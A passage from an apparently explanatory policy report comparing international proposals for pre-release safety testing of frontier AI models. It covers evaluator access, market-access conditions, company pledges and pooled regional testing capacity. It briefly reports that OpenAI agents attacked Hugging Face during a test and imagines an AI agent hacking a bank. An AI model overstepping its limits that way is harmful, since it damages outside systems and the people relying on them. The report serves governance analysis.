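This priority does not include testing frontier models. On the same day, at the same ITU summit, specialists held a testing workshop that drew on an ITU standards group's benchmarking work. The ITU therefore has technical work on evaluation that the commission could support. But a commission with developers as full members would be a poor choice to decide how those developers' models should be tested.

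The commission's members have shown some concern for safety. Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore all have leaders on the commission and also signed the Call for Control. These countries appear to be using different forums for different purposes, which is reasonable as long as one of the forums eventually makes someone responsible for testing.

### Who would test, and with what access

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Access to models | Relation to existing institutes |
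|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | "Qualified evaluators", undefined | "Sufficient" access; testing before release | Could use them, but does not name them |
| Paris Call | Independent experts and other third parties | Promised by developers, with no stated period before release | Recognises a role for the institutes' network |
| Bridgetown framework | Independent evaluators, still to be chosen | Left to negotiations | Could use them or duplicate them |
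| World AI Cooperation Organization | No testing role established | Unclear | No established link; China is outside the network |
| AI for Good Global Commission | No testing role in its stated priority | None in its stated priority | Separate work |

The Paris Call makes the most use of the existing institutes and is the only one of the five with written promises of access from developers. The Call for Control has broader support among governments and a better proposal for what should happen after a dangerous test result. Governments could combine the two calls without much difficulty, since several have signed both. They could ask the institutes' network to define a qualified evaluator, propose a few thresholds and specify how long before release a test should begin. The network would also need a budget for this.

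### Oversight without Washington or Beijing

The two governments with the most power over frontier AI have not agreed to most of these plans. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Brookings. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Without the two governments' agreement, a new body could write excellent standards but never get access to an American or Chinese model before its release.

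The two governments have not stayed away completely. The US Treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting, and Gill expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts in Bridgetown. But Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to the Bridgetown appeal. Supporters of new institutions have three main replies to the objection, and the best developed concerns markets.

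### Conditions on market access

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. This would add a sanction, which his communiqué had lacked, because a developer that ignores a foreign government's opinion may still want customers in that country. However, signing a set of principles is weak evidence of safety, and a more useful condition would be proof that a recognised institute had tested the model with enough time and access.

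For such a condition to work, a government would need a law that defines which models it covers, names an acceptable evaluator and lets an authority keep a model off the market. The European Union comes closest to having such a law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine providers that do not comply. These powers are for checking compliance and investigating serious risks. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before every release, but the Act still gives evaluators a stronger basis for their work than anything in the Paris Call.

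A country that shut out the leading American models would also hurt its own customers, including hospitals that would lose tools for finding flaws in their systems, so a threat of a permanent ban would not be very credible. A short delay until a test is complete is easier to defend and to carry out. The US government might still retaliate, since it has given CAISI the job of protecting American companies from foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

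Mottley proposed that the government of Barbados be able to switch off any AI product it buys, as a condition of purchase. She also thought that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power, so a seller could decline such terms, but would find that harder if many small states asked for the same clause. The switch would also do little if an agent hacked a bank, because the agent might come from a company that had never sold anything in Barbados. Liability rules would be more useful in that case.

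Access to the US market would provide the most leverage. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for a standards body backed by the government and funded by the companies, with a majority of independent members on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country could be required to pass them to enter the US market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

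Such a rule would apply the strongest market condition to the most important developers, and other governments could then accept the American results. But those governments would be relying on a body funded by the companies it tested. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models, and a Chinese company that does not need American customers could ignore it. The body might also displace CAISI as a supplier of tests. CAISI already examines models before release and is not funded by developers.

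All of these conditions apply when a company wants to sell something. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in a test, so a rule about sales would not have stopped them. Governments would also need rules on how developers run dangerous experiments, and for now only the governments of the countries where developers work can enforce such rules directly.

### Company signatures

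Company signatures are a practical way round a diplomatic deadlock because companies can sign even when their governments will not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call on the first day although the United States did not, and so made promises about access that the US government has never required of them by law. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was among the companies that signed at Seoul in 2024.

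Company pledges are weak because the most reluctant companies do not sign them, and those that do may not follow through, as the revised Hiroshima framework has shown. An institute could make a company's pledge firmer by turning it into a contract for a particular model, with a start date, a computing budget and a right to publish.

A company may be unable to keep its promise to a foreign institute even if it wants to, because a contract would not override a government order like the one in June that barred foreign nationals, including British testers, from two Anthropic models. Allied governments could ask the US government for a standing exemption for recognised safety testers, a much smaller request than joining a new institution.

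### Shared testing capacity

Countries can do some testing without anyone's permission. Anyone may run an open model, including the Chinese ones, and testers can examine most closed models through the public version after release. The institutes' joint exercises have shown that safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others. At Bridgetown, Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN scientific panel, said that models performed markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Researchers who speak those languages may find failures that a developer in California would miss, which would give the developer a commercial reason to listen to them.

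One proposal discussed at Bridgetown was for neighbouring countries to pool computing capacity. Several governments could then pay for a regional laboratory that none of them could afford alone, and its staff could run tests and receive incident warnings. Under Adan and colleagues' standard, such a laboratory would be fully independent only if it controlled its own computing and funding.

Shared capacity would let these countries check whether a developer's fix worked, watch for the same danger in open models and help their own hospitals respond. It would not give them access to an unreleased closed model, so they could not have made the hospital finding three weeks before release.

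Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The fund would pay for much more than testing, but a tenth of the target would cover UK AISI's budget for more than three years. The Bridgetown closing statement named no donors.
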